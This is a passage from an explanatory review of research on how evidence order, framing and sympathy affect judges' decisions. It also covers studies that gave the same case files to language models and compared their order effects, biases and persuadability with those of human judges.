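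Qiao and Lagnado's participants were closer to Bayes' rule than this imaginary juror. The researchers also asked how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were not, and used the answers to calculate what each person's next estimate should be. Participants' estimates did not differ significantly from these predictions at any step. This is compatible with recency because every prediction started from the person's own previous estimate, so small errors could build up over eight steps without being significant at any one step. The order may also have influenced how strong each piece seemed.

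People who judge only after hearing all the evidence may reason differently. According to the *story model*, which Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed in research on jurors, people combine the evidence into a story about what happened. Once the story is complete, which piece they heard first matters less. This would fit the German homicide experiment, in which the students also judged only at the end.

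The way people answer cannot fully explain recency, though. The Bonn participants who gave only a final judgment, without stating a leaning, still showed it. They saw the evidence one piece at a time and could not look back, whereas Qiao and Lagnado showed a set of evidence together to the people who judged it as a whole. Memory may therefore matter too. A judge with a written file can reread the first statement, so these results suggest less recency in a written procedure, provided the judge does not record a new estimate after every document.

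### The order of whole cases

The previous case could also influence a judge's decision. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, took their method from research on moral dilemmas. Most people approve of diverting a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five, and most disapprove of pushing a man in front of the tram to save the five. But people who consider the pushing case first tend to disapprove of diverting the tram as well.

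Troop and Lagnado ran five studies in which 1,023 participants, nearly all laypeople, decided pairs of life-or-death legal cases. In the first study, 199 people imagined being the judge in two court applications. In each, a hospital patient wanted to end his life at the hospital so that two other patients could receive his organs, and the judge had to decide whether this would be lawful. One patient had multiple sclerosis and the other had long-term depression. When the researchers tested each case separately on about a dozen people, 82% approved of the application from the patient with multiple sclerosis and 42% approved of the one from the patient with depression.

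Across the five studies, order affected decisions in both civil and criminal cases, but only for one case in each pair. Decisions in the other case stayed about the same whether people saw it first or second. Where order did matter, some decisions moved towards the decision in the preceding case (assimilation) and others moved away from it (contrast).

A wish to be consistent does not easily explain this pattern, because someone who wants two rulings to match should move the second towards the first, whichever case comes first. Alternatively, one case may draw attention to a consideration that people would otherwise have missed in the other, which could explain a one-sided effect in either direction. But when Troop and Lagnado drew attention to the information they thought responsible, they did not get the same effect, so the cause remains unknown.

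A lower court that applies a binding precedent from a higher court is following the law, even if it would have ruled differently without the precedent. But the precedent itself may depend on which of two cases reached a court first. An earlier decision can also influence a later one without settling it. Troop and Lagnado cite a 2016 experiment on whether copying 8% of a piece of music infringed copyright. Participants' answers depended on whether they had seen a precedent that copying 1% was never an infringement or one that copying 50% always was.

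The best-known evidence from real cases is weaker than its reputation suggests. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, analysed 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, and returned to about 65% after a break. Many readers concluded that hungry or tired judges refuse parole.

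Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the cases were not heard in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted in further analyses. Andreas Glöckner, one of the Bonn experimenters, later used simulations to show that sensible planning could produce part of the drop. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will hear mostly unsuccessful ones then. Without random assignment, we cannot tell from the data how much of the pattern, if any, comes from the order of cases.

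### Gains, losses and the wording of a case

Most research on wording starts from *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Whether something counts as a loss depends on the *reference point*, the situation a person compares the outcome with. In one experiment, students who did not own a mug would pay at most $2.87 for it (the median answer), while students who had just received the same mug wanted at least $7.12 to give it up. The second group wanted more because they thought of parting with the mug as a loss.

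Lawyers can often choose a reference point for the judge. The builder's lawyer could describe the same unpaid bill as a loss of money already spent on drains and labour or as an expected payment that the builder has not received, and the first description sounds worse.

In *Gains, Losses, and Judges*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018) report eight experiments with a total of 1,186 judges recruited at judicial education conferences. Each judge read one of two versions of a case, chosen at random. The researchers consider the versions economically identical in all eight experiments, but some pairs differ in more than wording.

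The two versions of the vaccine case differ almost only in wording. A drug company had to choose between two vaccines against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one version, the first vaccine would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In the other version, 400 people would die with the first vaccine, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The company chose the first vaccine. Of the judges who read about lives saved, 91% considered this the appropriate choice, compared with 74% of those who read about deaths.

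Bankruptcy judges faced a similar choice between two plans for a failing business with $600,000 in unsecured debt. One plan had a certain outcome, and the other had a one-third chance of paying the whole debt and a two-thirds chance of paying none of it. When judges read that under the certain plan "$200,000 of the unsecured debt will be paid", 92% chose it. When they read that $400,000 would remain unpaid, which is the same outcome, 73% did. Rachlinski and Wistrich admit that some judges may have read the figures as minimums, with at least $200,000 paid in one version and at least $400,000 unpaid in the other. The certain plan would then be better in the first version.

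In both experiments, most judges preferred the certain option under either wording. The researchers modelled these cases on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, where wording had a much larger effect on ordinary respondents. In that problem, 72% chose the certain option when it was described in terms of lives saved, and 22% did when it was described in terms of deaths. The judges' choices shifted by 17 and 18.5 points. No laypeople answered the judges' versions, so the smaller shifts might come from legal training or from the legal setting.

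The two versions of a salary dispute differed in a few facts as well as in wording. In both, a contract entitled a consultant to a "fair salary" after the first year. In one version, the company cut the consultant's pay by 7% when there was no inflation, and nine of 20 judges found this unfair. In the other, it raised the pay by 5% when inflation was 12%, and none of 20 judges found this unfair. The researchers describe both as a 7% loss of purchasing power. The second loss is closer to 6%, but this small difference can hardly explain the result. The researchers themselves raise a better objection, that the judges may have thought of national inflation instead of the local rate in the story.

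Judges considered a dispute in which a state agency facing a drought cancelled a property developer's water rights. When the developer had only an option to buy the water and had paid nothing, 87% of judges upheld the decision. When the developer had already bought the rights and would get a refund, 76% upheld it. In both versions, the developer ended up with no water and the same amount of money. But a developer with an option might never have used it, so a judge could reasonably think less was at stake.

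Utah judges decided whether to undo the sale of a video game because both sides had been mistaken about what it was. In one version, a seller had sold a game worth $38,000 for $1, and 41% of judges would have undone the sale. In the other, a buyer had paid $38,000 for a game worth $1, and 82% would have undone it. Only 49 judges answered, and suspicion of the seller in the second version might have contributed to the gap. A seller who puts a common game among expensive ones at $38,000 may look dishonest, even though the case states that both sides were mistaken.

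Florida judges considered the case of a 61-year-old man who claimed age discrimination by a college. When the college had refused to hire him, 14% of judges ruled in his favour. When it had dismissed him, 30% did. The law applies the same standard to both decisions. The main evidence was a supervisor's note that questioned his energy and his understanding of today's students. This note could mean one thing about a stranger and another about an employee the supervisor had seen at work. Rachlinski and Wistrich reply that a note about a stranger is more likely to rest on a stereotype, which should have helped the rejected applicant.

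In the other two experiments, judges decided on sums of money. In one, a hospital's negligence left a man permanently blind. The median award for lost enjoyment of life was $1.5 million when he was already blind and the hospital had ruined an operation that would have restored his sight, compared with $2.5 million when he could still see before the operation. Judges may have assumed that a man who had been blind for four years had partly adapted, although the file described the same difficulties in both versions.

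In the other scenario, a flooring company broke a contract because performing it would have left the company $1,000 worse off. Judges awarded the customer an average of $8,000 when the company wanted to avoid a loss and $10,400 when it wanted to take a more profitable job. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Damages should depend on the customer's loss, which was the same in both versions, so the company's motive should not have affected the award.

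Rachlinski and Wistrich acknowledge most of these alternative explanations but argue that each fits only one or two cases, while loss aversion fits all eight. This is a reasonable argument for loss aversion as a common cause, but it is less convincing about how much of each difference is improper, because several of the changes could give a judge a reason to rule differently. The vaccine and bankruptcy cases provide the cleanest estimates. In an earlier experiment they describe, which is also fairly clean, 47% of 38 administrative law judges in New York City thought it unfair to add $50 to the rent of tenants who paid by credit card, but only 5% thought it unfair to take $50 off for tenants who paid in cash.

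The law sometimes distinguishes gains from losses. Under the US Constitution, for example, the government must hold a hearing before it takes away someone's welfare benefits, but new applicants do not have the same protection. A judge who treats recipients and applicants differently on this point is following a legal rule, whatever the rule's psychological origin.

### Advice on a settlement

A lawsuit can create gains and losses without any special wording, because a settlement gives the plaintiff money and costs the defendant money. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), the study by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich that also included the $75,000 motion, tested whether this affects magistrate judges. The case was a copyright claim for $200,000. The plaintiff had a 50% chance of winning, and each side would pay $50,000 in legal fees if the case went to trial.

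Some judges advised the plaintiff, who had an offer of $60,000. A trial was worth 0.5 × $200,000 − $50,000 = $50,000 on average, so the offer was $10,000 better. Other judges advised the defendant, who could settle for $140,000. A trial would cost 0.5 × $200,000 + $50,000 = $150,000 on average, so settling was again $10,000 better. According to Rachlinski and Wistrich's later account, 40% of judges favoured settlement for the plaintiff and 25% for the defendant.

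People often avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it to escape a certain loss, and the judges' advice fits this pattern. But the judges were advising a party about its own interests, and a party may reasonably care about more than the average outcome. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how judges might encourage settlements than of how they decide claims.

### Sympathy for a party

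A story can also make one side more likeable. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) ran experiments on whether judges' feelings about litigants affect their rulings, using cases on subjects including illegal immigration, medical marijuana, strip searches and credit card debt. Judges say they set such feelings aside, as their oath requires, but Wistrich and colleagues concluded that they cannot reliably do so. The researchers think feelings can influence a ruling when the law is unclear, the facts are in dispute or the judge has wide discretion.

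A more sympathetic story usually contains different facts, so its effect is not a framing effect in the strict sense. Suppose one version of the builder's file adds that the builder needs the money for a child's medical treatment. The two versions describe different situations, so the principle of invariance does not require the same decision. But the child's illness has no bearing on a reasonable price for the work, so it should not raise the award. It could properly matter if the judge were deciding how quickly the householder had to pay. An experimenter who changes a party's story therefore has to establish which facts the law allows the judge to consider.

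The flooring case belongs with these experiments as well as with those on gains and losses. The company's motive was a fact of the case, and Rachlinski and Wistrich suspect that it worked through emotion, because a company that breaks its word for extra profit seems greedy, while one facing a loss seems desperate.

### Looking at a case both ways

Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that judges consider a disputed right both as a possible gain and as a possible loss before they rule. They also advise judges to ask lawyers for both descriptions and to avoid hurrying, since time pressure makes framing effects stronger. In the builder's case, the judge could first think of the householder as losing the money for the extras, then of the builder as losing the cost of the work, and check whether the award stays the same.

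Rachlinski and Wistrich doubt that considering both versions of a case will be enough to prevent framing effects. Opposing lawyers may not cancel out each other's descriptions, because in about a third of cases at least one party has no lawyer, and lawyers are susceptible to framing too. Many disputes also have a natural frame that is hard to escape. Losing a right, for example, never feels quite like failing to gain one. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a study in which 31% of people who answered both versions of the disease problem still gave inconsistent answers. None of the eight experiments with judges tested the remedy. Each judge saw only one version of a case, so it is unknown how many would have changed their ruling after considering the other.

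## The judges' experiments repeated on language models

Researchers have also given language models case files that people had already judged. This allows the closest comparison between people and models, because both answer the same question using the same facts and law. Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, so they are older than those on sale in December 2026.

### The Polish criminal cases

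In the Polish experiment, suspects seemed guiltier when the incriminating evidence came last. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave the same six cases to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (May 13, 2024 version) and GPT-5.2 (December 11, 2025 version). A member of the original team translated the cases into English.

The procedure followed the human one closely. The model rated each suspect's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), with an intermediate rating in some trials. A program chose the case, the order and the number of ratings at random, and nothing carried over from one trial to the next. Bessis and colleagues ran 720 trials per model under each set of instructions, to match the 715 final ratings that 120 people had given. With instructions close to the human ones, these were the mean final ratings:

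| Decider | Intermediate rating | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

Both models showed a recency effect, as people had. Averaged over trials with and without an intermediate rating, the order effect was about 1.5 points for GPT-4o, 1.3 for people and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. The human figure combines laypeople and lawyers, but the judges among them showed nearly the same effect. On these cases, the newer model, GPT-5.2, was less sensitive to order than the judges, while GPT-4o was at least as sensitive.

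The 0.23 gap for GPT-5.2 is a rough figure. The model's ratings differed far more between cases than between orders, and the random draw gave each group a slightly different mix of cases. That difference in mix alone could move the gap by about a quarter of a point. It is much more certain that order has some effect, because the effect appeared under every set of instructions Bessis and colleagues tried.

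They also repeated the test at a lower *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The average ratings at temperatures of 1 and 0.2 correlated at 0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2. This is good evidence that GPT-4o's order effect does not depend on random variation. It is weaker evidence for GPT-5.2, whose order effect is tiny compared with the differences between cases. The correlation could still be about 0.99 if the order effect had vanished at the lower temperature.

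Bessis and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. They suggest that in ordinary writing later statements often update or conclude earlier ones, and that people may save their strongest argument for last. A model trained on such writing could learn to give the last part more weight. This would sometimes be sensible, as with the boy's retraction in one of the drug cases. Reversing the order of the evidence also changes how far each part is from the question at the end of the prompt, so Bessis and colleagues propose adding filler text to separate the effect of distance from that of order.

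### The effect of an intermediate rating

Asking for an intermediate rating widened the gap between the two orders for people and both models, but in different ways. People's final ratings moved further towards the last part, by 0.54 points when it was exonerating and 0.39 when it was incriminating. The extra question raised GPT-4o's final guilt ratings in both orders, by 0.70 points when the exonerating part came last and 1.27 when the incriminating part did. GPT-5.2's final ratings hardly changed when the exonerating part came last, but were 0.33 points higher when the incriminating part did.

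Bessis and colleagues mention that the model's first rating may act as an anchor for its second. This fits only half of GPT-4o's pattern. A rating given after the incriminating part was probably high, so anchoring would keep the final rating high. But a rating given after the exonerating part was probably low, so anchoring should have lowered the final rating, which instead rose by more than a point. Bessis and colleagues suggest asking an unrelated question halfway through, to see whether any extra step has the same effect.

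When people decide, requiring a preliminary assessment helps the side that goes last, but with GPT-4o it would have harmed the suspect whichever side went last.

### Instructions to be careful

Bessis and colleagues then changed the instructions in three ways, drawing on OpenAI's advice about writing prompts. In one version, they told the model to act as a legal expert and stressed impartiality. In another, they told it to take its time and reason thoroughly. In the third, they told it to be ready to justify its rating with details from the case.

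None of the three instructions removed the order effect. Telling GPT-4o to reason thoroughly reduced the effect by 0.32 points, about a fifth. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased the effect by 0.39 points, nearly doubling it. For each model, the other two instructions made no reliable difference. An intermediate rating also raised GPT-5.2's final ratings by more with the legal-expert or justification instruction than without it.

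These were weak tests of careful reasoning because the model always had to answer with only a number. This gave it little opportunity to take its time, and even when it was told to be ready to justify its rating, it never had to do so. Bessis and colleagues deliberately didn't ask for written reasoning because it would have added intermediate steps of the kind they were trying to vary. A model that writes an analysis first, as in Suttle and Lillis's prompt, might be either more or less sensitive to order.

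### A war-crimes appeal

The Polish cases were about whether suspects had done what they were accused of. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago Law School, tested models on questions of law instead, using two experiments that other researchers had designed for US federal judges.

For the first of these experiments, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave 32 judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal. They used a case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, with small changes, and the briefs focused on one easily understood legal issue. The researchers varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with a weak precedent and, separately, whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically.

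Judges upheld the decision 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other. The precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons also gave that impression, because they discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's personal characteristics.

These figures are imprecise because there were so few judges. If about half of them judged each defendant, the real difference could be anywhere from roughly 15 to 75 points, and the experiment could easily have missed a precedent effect of 30 points. But a larger experiment supports the general finding. In *Judges in the Lab*, 299 judges from seven countries decided an international criminal appeal, and the effect of precedent was barely detectable. The researchers estimate that it was smaller than the effects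 of the defendant's irrelevant attributes and of a sentence anchor, although it could have been a little larger.

Law students decided the war-crimes appeal quite differently from judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. The students' decisions were strongly associated with the precedent but not with sympathy for the defendant.

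Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the appeal to GPT-4o and found that the model resembled the students. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but the sympathetic portrait did not. Posner and Saran then tried and failed to make it decide more like the judges, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it outright to consider sympathy. Their post *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Anthropic's model Claude drafted and they lightly edited, says that GPT-4o acknowledged sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

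A few unsuccessful prompts cannot establish the post's further claim that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. Training is at least as plausible a cause. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner pointed out that AI learns law from the formal reasoning in judicial opinions. If published opinions leave out sympathy even when it influenced the judge, as the reasons in the 2016 experiment did, a model trained on them has little chance to learn that sympathy matters.

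### A car accident and a choice of laws

Posner and Saran's second study used a civil case from *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann 2024). In the original experiment, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a dispute over a car accident. The main question was which state's law applied. Depending on whether the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota, judges had to use either a firm rule, which selects the law of the place where the accident happened, or an open-ended standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers also varied whether the accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska or the reverse, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

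This time, sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges, and the evidence that the law affected their decisions was weak. In their own summary, in Lutzi's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought, by Holger Spamann & Daniel M. Klerman* (2023), the researchers add that judges who were supposed to use the standard tended to decide according to the rule, and that judges somewhat favoured plaintiffs under both. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap damages.

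Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-5, a model from August 2025. According to the University of Chicago Law School's report of Posner's lecture, the AI models applied the governing rules consistently and without mistakes, whereas the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors. If a model reaches the correct result in every version, sympathy for a party cannot have affected its decisions. The judges had also ignored sympathy in this case, so they differed from the models in how they applied the law.

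A perfect score requires an agreed right answer. The rule provides one because everyone knew where the accident happened, but the standard requires a court to weigh a dispute's connections with different states, and good lawyers can disagree about the result. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that GPT-5 can apply a known legal test consistently. It is weaker evidence about disputes like those in Suttle and Lillis's tests, on which appellate judges had split.

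### Whether judges should depart from a rule

Posner and Saran give two reasons not to conclude that the models are better judges. First, in a passage quoted by Norton and Rapoport (2025), they argue that the apparent weakness of human judges is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral, social or policy consequences. Second, they argue that because GPT-4o decided the appeal almost as the students did, it must be a worse judge than professionals unless students are better judges than professionals.

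The argument from the students is not convincing, because professional judges can be better than students overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's personality.

The argument about bad consequences is stronger in general, but the war-crimes appeal is a poor example of it. Spamann and Klöhn chose legally irrelevant personal details, and the judges did not mention them in their reasons. A judge who departs from a rule for the sake of justice can explain why, and a higher court can then review that explanation. Norton, a bankruptcy judge, describes a more open way of handling a bad rule. When binding law compels a result she dislikes, she applies it, but she may explain her disagreement and urge the higher court to reconsider.

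GPT-4o's response to the precedent is not clearly right either. Spamann and Klöhn call the precedent weak. A judge may give a weak precedent little weight without breaking any rule, so a model that responds strongly to one could be following it too closely. The experiment measures only how much the precedent changed each decider's rulings, so it can't show how much weight the precedent deserved.

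Posner also said in the lecture that the reasons in an AI's opinion may not be what produced its decision. This concern is fair, but it applies to human judges too. In the war-crimes experiment, the judges' written reasons did not show what had influenced them, and only comparing several versions of the case revealed it.

### Retired judges and the average sentence

Sentencing usually has no agreed right answer, so researchers need another benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the average sentence given by 123 retired Israeli judges in two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers gave the cases to GPT, Gemini and Claude models with no extra help, with a few worked examples, or with an instruction to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average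 than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers conclude that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than human judges.

A model that beats the judges on this benchmark is not always closer to the correct sentence, although the researchers argue that it is closer to any plausible one. Suppose that equal numbers of judges choose 5, 8 and 11 years. The average is 8 years, and the judges' sentences are 2 years away from it on average. A model that always chooses 9 years is only 1 year away, so it counts as more accurate. But if the correct sentence is 5 years, as a third of the judges believe, the model is wrong by 4 years every time, while the judges are wrong by 3 years on average.

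The benchmark can also hide a bias that judges and models share. If a prosecutor's high demand had raised every judge's sentence, the average would be too high, and a model influenced by the same demand would look accurate.

Lower variation is still valuable, because an offender's sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. But the comparison somewhat exaggerates the models' advantage, because it sets 123 different judges against repeated runs of one model, which are more like asking a single judge the same question many times. Nobody knows how much one of these judges would vary if they could decide the same case again with no memory of it.

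### Consistent answers and shared bias

A mock-jury experiment found low variation and bias in the same models. Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, used an eight-page transcript of an invented sexual assault trial that Fraser and colleagues had earlier given to human mock jurors. The transcript's 24 versions varied the defendant's race (Black or White) and job (landscaper or dentist), the number of alleged victims (one or five), and the delay before the report (5, 20 or 35 years). GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 20, 2024 version) each judged every transcript 32 times, producing 2,304 responses.

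The models gave higher probabilities of guilt than people had, about 64% on average compared with 59%, yet they returned guilty verdicts in only 21% of trials, compared with 49% for people. Their ratings also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points for Claude, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 11.8 for o1-preview, compared with 22 to 32 for people, depending on the version.

Despite this consistency, the models as a group were harsher on White defendants, as the human jurors had been. The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.58 times as high for a White defendant as for a Black one, and 1.25 times as high for the dentist as for the landscaper. Race significantly affected the probabilities given by GPT-4o and o1-preview, but not those given by Claude.

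The odds of a guilty verdict were 18 times as high with five alleged victims as with one. Given the overall rate of 21%, that implies guilty verdicts in roughly 38% of cases with five alleged victims and 3% with one. The odds were 1.6 times as high after a delay of 5 years as after 35. Both effects may be partly justified, because memories can fade and several accusers can support each other, although most legal systems restrict the use of other allegations. Race and occupation give a juror no comparable reason to convict.

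Claude's very low standard deviation across all 24 versions is not entirely a good sign, since it partly reflects how little the number of alleged victims changed Claude's ratings. Sun and colleagues had expected o1-preview to show the least bias because it was built for reasoning, but of the three models it reacted most strongly to both the number of allegations and the delay.

The results also depended on whether the models judged the two versions separately or side by side. When the researchers presented both versions together and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty, they found no racial bias in GPT-4o or o1-preview, though both had been harsher on White defendants when judging one version at a time. In the side-by-side test, o1-preview also consistently treated the landscaper as the more likely offender, whereas separate judgments had gone slightly against the dentist.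 Claude mostly refused to choose. Asking a model to compare two parties is therefore a poor way to find out how it would treat each in a separate case.

A model can give consistent answers and still be biased, because variation and bias are different kinds of error. For example, a model might put the probability of guilt at 62% for every Black defendant and 65% for every White one. Its answers would never vary when the case was repeated, but they would be biased against White defendants. Averaging a hundred runs would leave the 3-percentage-point gap unchanged, because averaging only cancels errors that go in different directions.

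GPT-4o's results on the Polish cases show the same combination. The order effect was only slightly larger for GPT-4o than for people, but the test statistic that compares the effect with the unexplained variation was 425 for GPT-4o and 54 for people. Most of that difference comes from the model's steadier answers. People who disagree may correct one another on a jury or on appeal. Bessis and colleagues warn that if many decision-makers rely on the same model, its bias could spread to all their cases.

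### Why a model might resist sympathy but not order

GPT-4o disregarded the facts that made a defendant sympathetic in Posner and Saran's experiment, but the order of the evidence changed its ratings in the Polish cases. One possible explanation is that the prompt states the sympathetic facts, so a model can identify them and set them aside, as GPT-4o explicitly did in its answers. The order of the evidence is not stated in any sentence that the model could disregard. The model also receives only one order, so the prompt contains no information about how its answer would have differed under the other.

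The mock-jury experiment suggests that this is not the full explanation. The transcript stated the defendant's race and occupation too, and both still had some influence on the models. The type of question may matter just as much. In the appeal and the car accident case, the answer depended on a legal test that also indicates which facts are irrelevant. In the Polish and mock-jury cases, the model had to estimate how likely someone was to have committed a crime. No rule fixes how much weight to give a laboratory report or a witness who changes his story, which leaves more room for irrelevant influences.

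Research on people shows a similar divide. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude that laypeople usually behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks. The Polish experiment, which required no legal analysis, showed no clear difference between judges and laypeople.

The response formats also differed. GPT-4o had to answer with just a number in the Polish cases, while its answers in the appeal discussed the facts it was dismissing. An experimenter could separate these explanations by varying sympathy and the order of the evidence within one case, then asking the same model for a ruling on the law in some runs and a probability of guilt in others, with and without written reasons.

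### Case files that the models may have seen

Language models learn from published text, which may include these experiments. Harvard Law School's list of Holger Spamann's publications links to replication files for the 2016 article on the war-crimes appeal. The appeal comes from a real case, and the choice-of-law paper had circulated since 2021, four years before GPT-5 appeared.

A model's familiarity with the original experiments could distort the results in either direction. A model trained on articles about judges' sympathy for defendants might recognise the test and avoid the known mistake, while one trained on articles about mock jurors might reproduce the jurors' answers. Sun and colleagues chose a recent experiment so that the human jurors and the models' training text would reflect similar social attitudes. This makes the comparison of attitudes fairer, but the training text could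 still have included the experiment.

The risk of memorisation seems greatest for GPT-5's perfect score, because a paper about following the law has to explain which result the law requires. In the war-crimes appeal, GPT-4o's decisions changed with the precedent, so a memorised verdict cannot explain them. GPT-4o could still have learned from the published findings to ignore sympathy.

The GPT-4o version was probably not imitating the human results on the Polish cases, because it dates from a year before the article that reported them and its higher ratings after an intermediate judgment do not match what people did. GPT-5.2 came out after that article, which included the cases in English, and about eight months after Bessis and colleagues had a public repository for their own materials. Familiarity with the cases might therefore partly explain its smaller order effect, but there is no direct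 evidence of this, and the files contain no correct rating for a model to memorise.

New cases would be a better test. Researchers could write unpublished files with the same structure as the old ones and give them to people and models at the same time. For the choice-of-law experiment, they could invent two states and include their statutes in the file, so that a model would have to apply those statutes instead of relying on an answer it had already seen.

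## Swapping the order of the parties before a model judge

In the Polish criminal cases, changing the order of the evidence raised or lowered a rating of guilt. A civil court has to name a winner, so changing the order matters most when it changes who wins. Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties in appeals that had divided real judges, with models arguing both sides and other models deciding.

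### Fifteen appeals and four advocates

Five of the 15 appeals came from the United States, five from England and Wales, and five from Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case, so there was no agreed verdict to mark a model against. OpenAI's o1 model summarised every case in three paragraphs of facts and two of legal argument.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then acted as advocates, writing 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words each, covering both sides of every case. They had only the facts and the central legal issue for half of the arguments, and also a summary of what the real lawyers had argued for the rest. For each trial, a program picked a case and one argument per party, always from two different advocates, and gave the same prompt to all 20 judge set-ups. The judges were large and small models from 2025, many of them tested with both more and less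 reasoning.

### Measuring how far the advocate matters

Suttle and Lillis use the advocate's identity as a stand-in for the quality of the argument. Each advocate appears on either side at random, so a judge that ignored the arguments would let each one win about half the time. If two advocates meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ of those trials, the judge's *pairwise persuadability* is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

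The score is 0 when the two advocates win equally often, 0.25 when one wins 75% of the time, and 0.5 when one always wins. *Population persuadability* combines all six pairings of the four advocates on the same scale.

Population persuadability ranged from 0.08 for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning to 0.20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning. In each judge's most uneven pairing, the score ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, so the stronger advocate won 63% to 91% of trials, depending on the judge. A party with a weak advocate would do much worse before some of these models than before others.

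These scores are slightly too high because the formula drops the sign of the difference, just as Huang and colleagues dropped it from the anchoring index. With about 100 trials per pairing, a judge that ignored the arguments would still score about 0.04.

A judge may score low either because it has formed its own view of the law or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. A judge that always chose the party named second would score close to zero, because the better advocate is equally likely to be named first or second.

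Legal content explains part of the advocates' success. Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, and gave only one copy the real lawyers' arguments. The informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but its share of the wins ranged from only 51% to 68%. The judges were also usually less persuadable in the Irish cases than in the American ones. Suttle and Lillis had reasoned that models know less Irish law, so this pattern would suggest that the judges respond to legal substance. But there were only five cases per country, so the difference could equally be due to the particular cases.

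The model judges also had preferences that lawyers may not share. Gemini 3 Pro favoured the advocate who made fewer points, and the Qwen models favoured the one who made more. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and agreed on the better one in only 100. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did.

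### What changed when the parties changed places

Suttle and Lillis took the trials in which GPT-4o had argued against GPT-5.1 and reran them with the order of the parties reversed. They chose this match because it was the most uneven, which should make the winner less likely to change. Reversal still changed the winner in 11% to 58% of pairs, depending on the set-up. For most set-ups, the percentages correspond to 116 pairs of prompts.

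The swap reversed the order of the parties' arguments and of their names, which appear several times at the end of the prompt, but left the facts unchanged. A judge that favours the second position may therefore be favouring the last argument or the last name.

The direction of the flips can be worked out from the published figures. In every flipped pair, the same position won twice. Let A be the share of pairs in which the first position won both times, and B the share in which the second did. In all other pairs the same party won both times, once from each position. The flip rate f is therefore A + B, and the share p of all decisions that went to the party presented first is A + (1 − f)/2. Solving for A and B gives

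A = (f + 2p − 1)/2 and B = (f − 2p + 1)/2.

Applied to ten of the 20 set-ups, the formulas give these results, in rounded percentages:

| Judge set-up | Winner changed (f) | First party won (p) | First position won both (A) | Second position won both (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger budget | 11 | 51 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17 | 51 | 9 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger budget | 18 | 44 | 3 | 16 |
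| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 22 | 41 | 2 | 20 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24 | 57 | 19 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 26 | 41 | 3 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 31 | 58 | 23 | 8 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35 | 35 | 3 | 32 |
| Magistral Small | 38 | 41 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58 | 51 | 30 | 28 |

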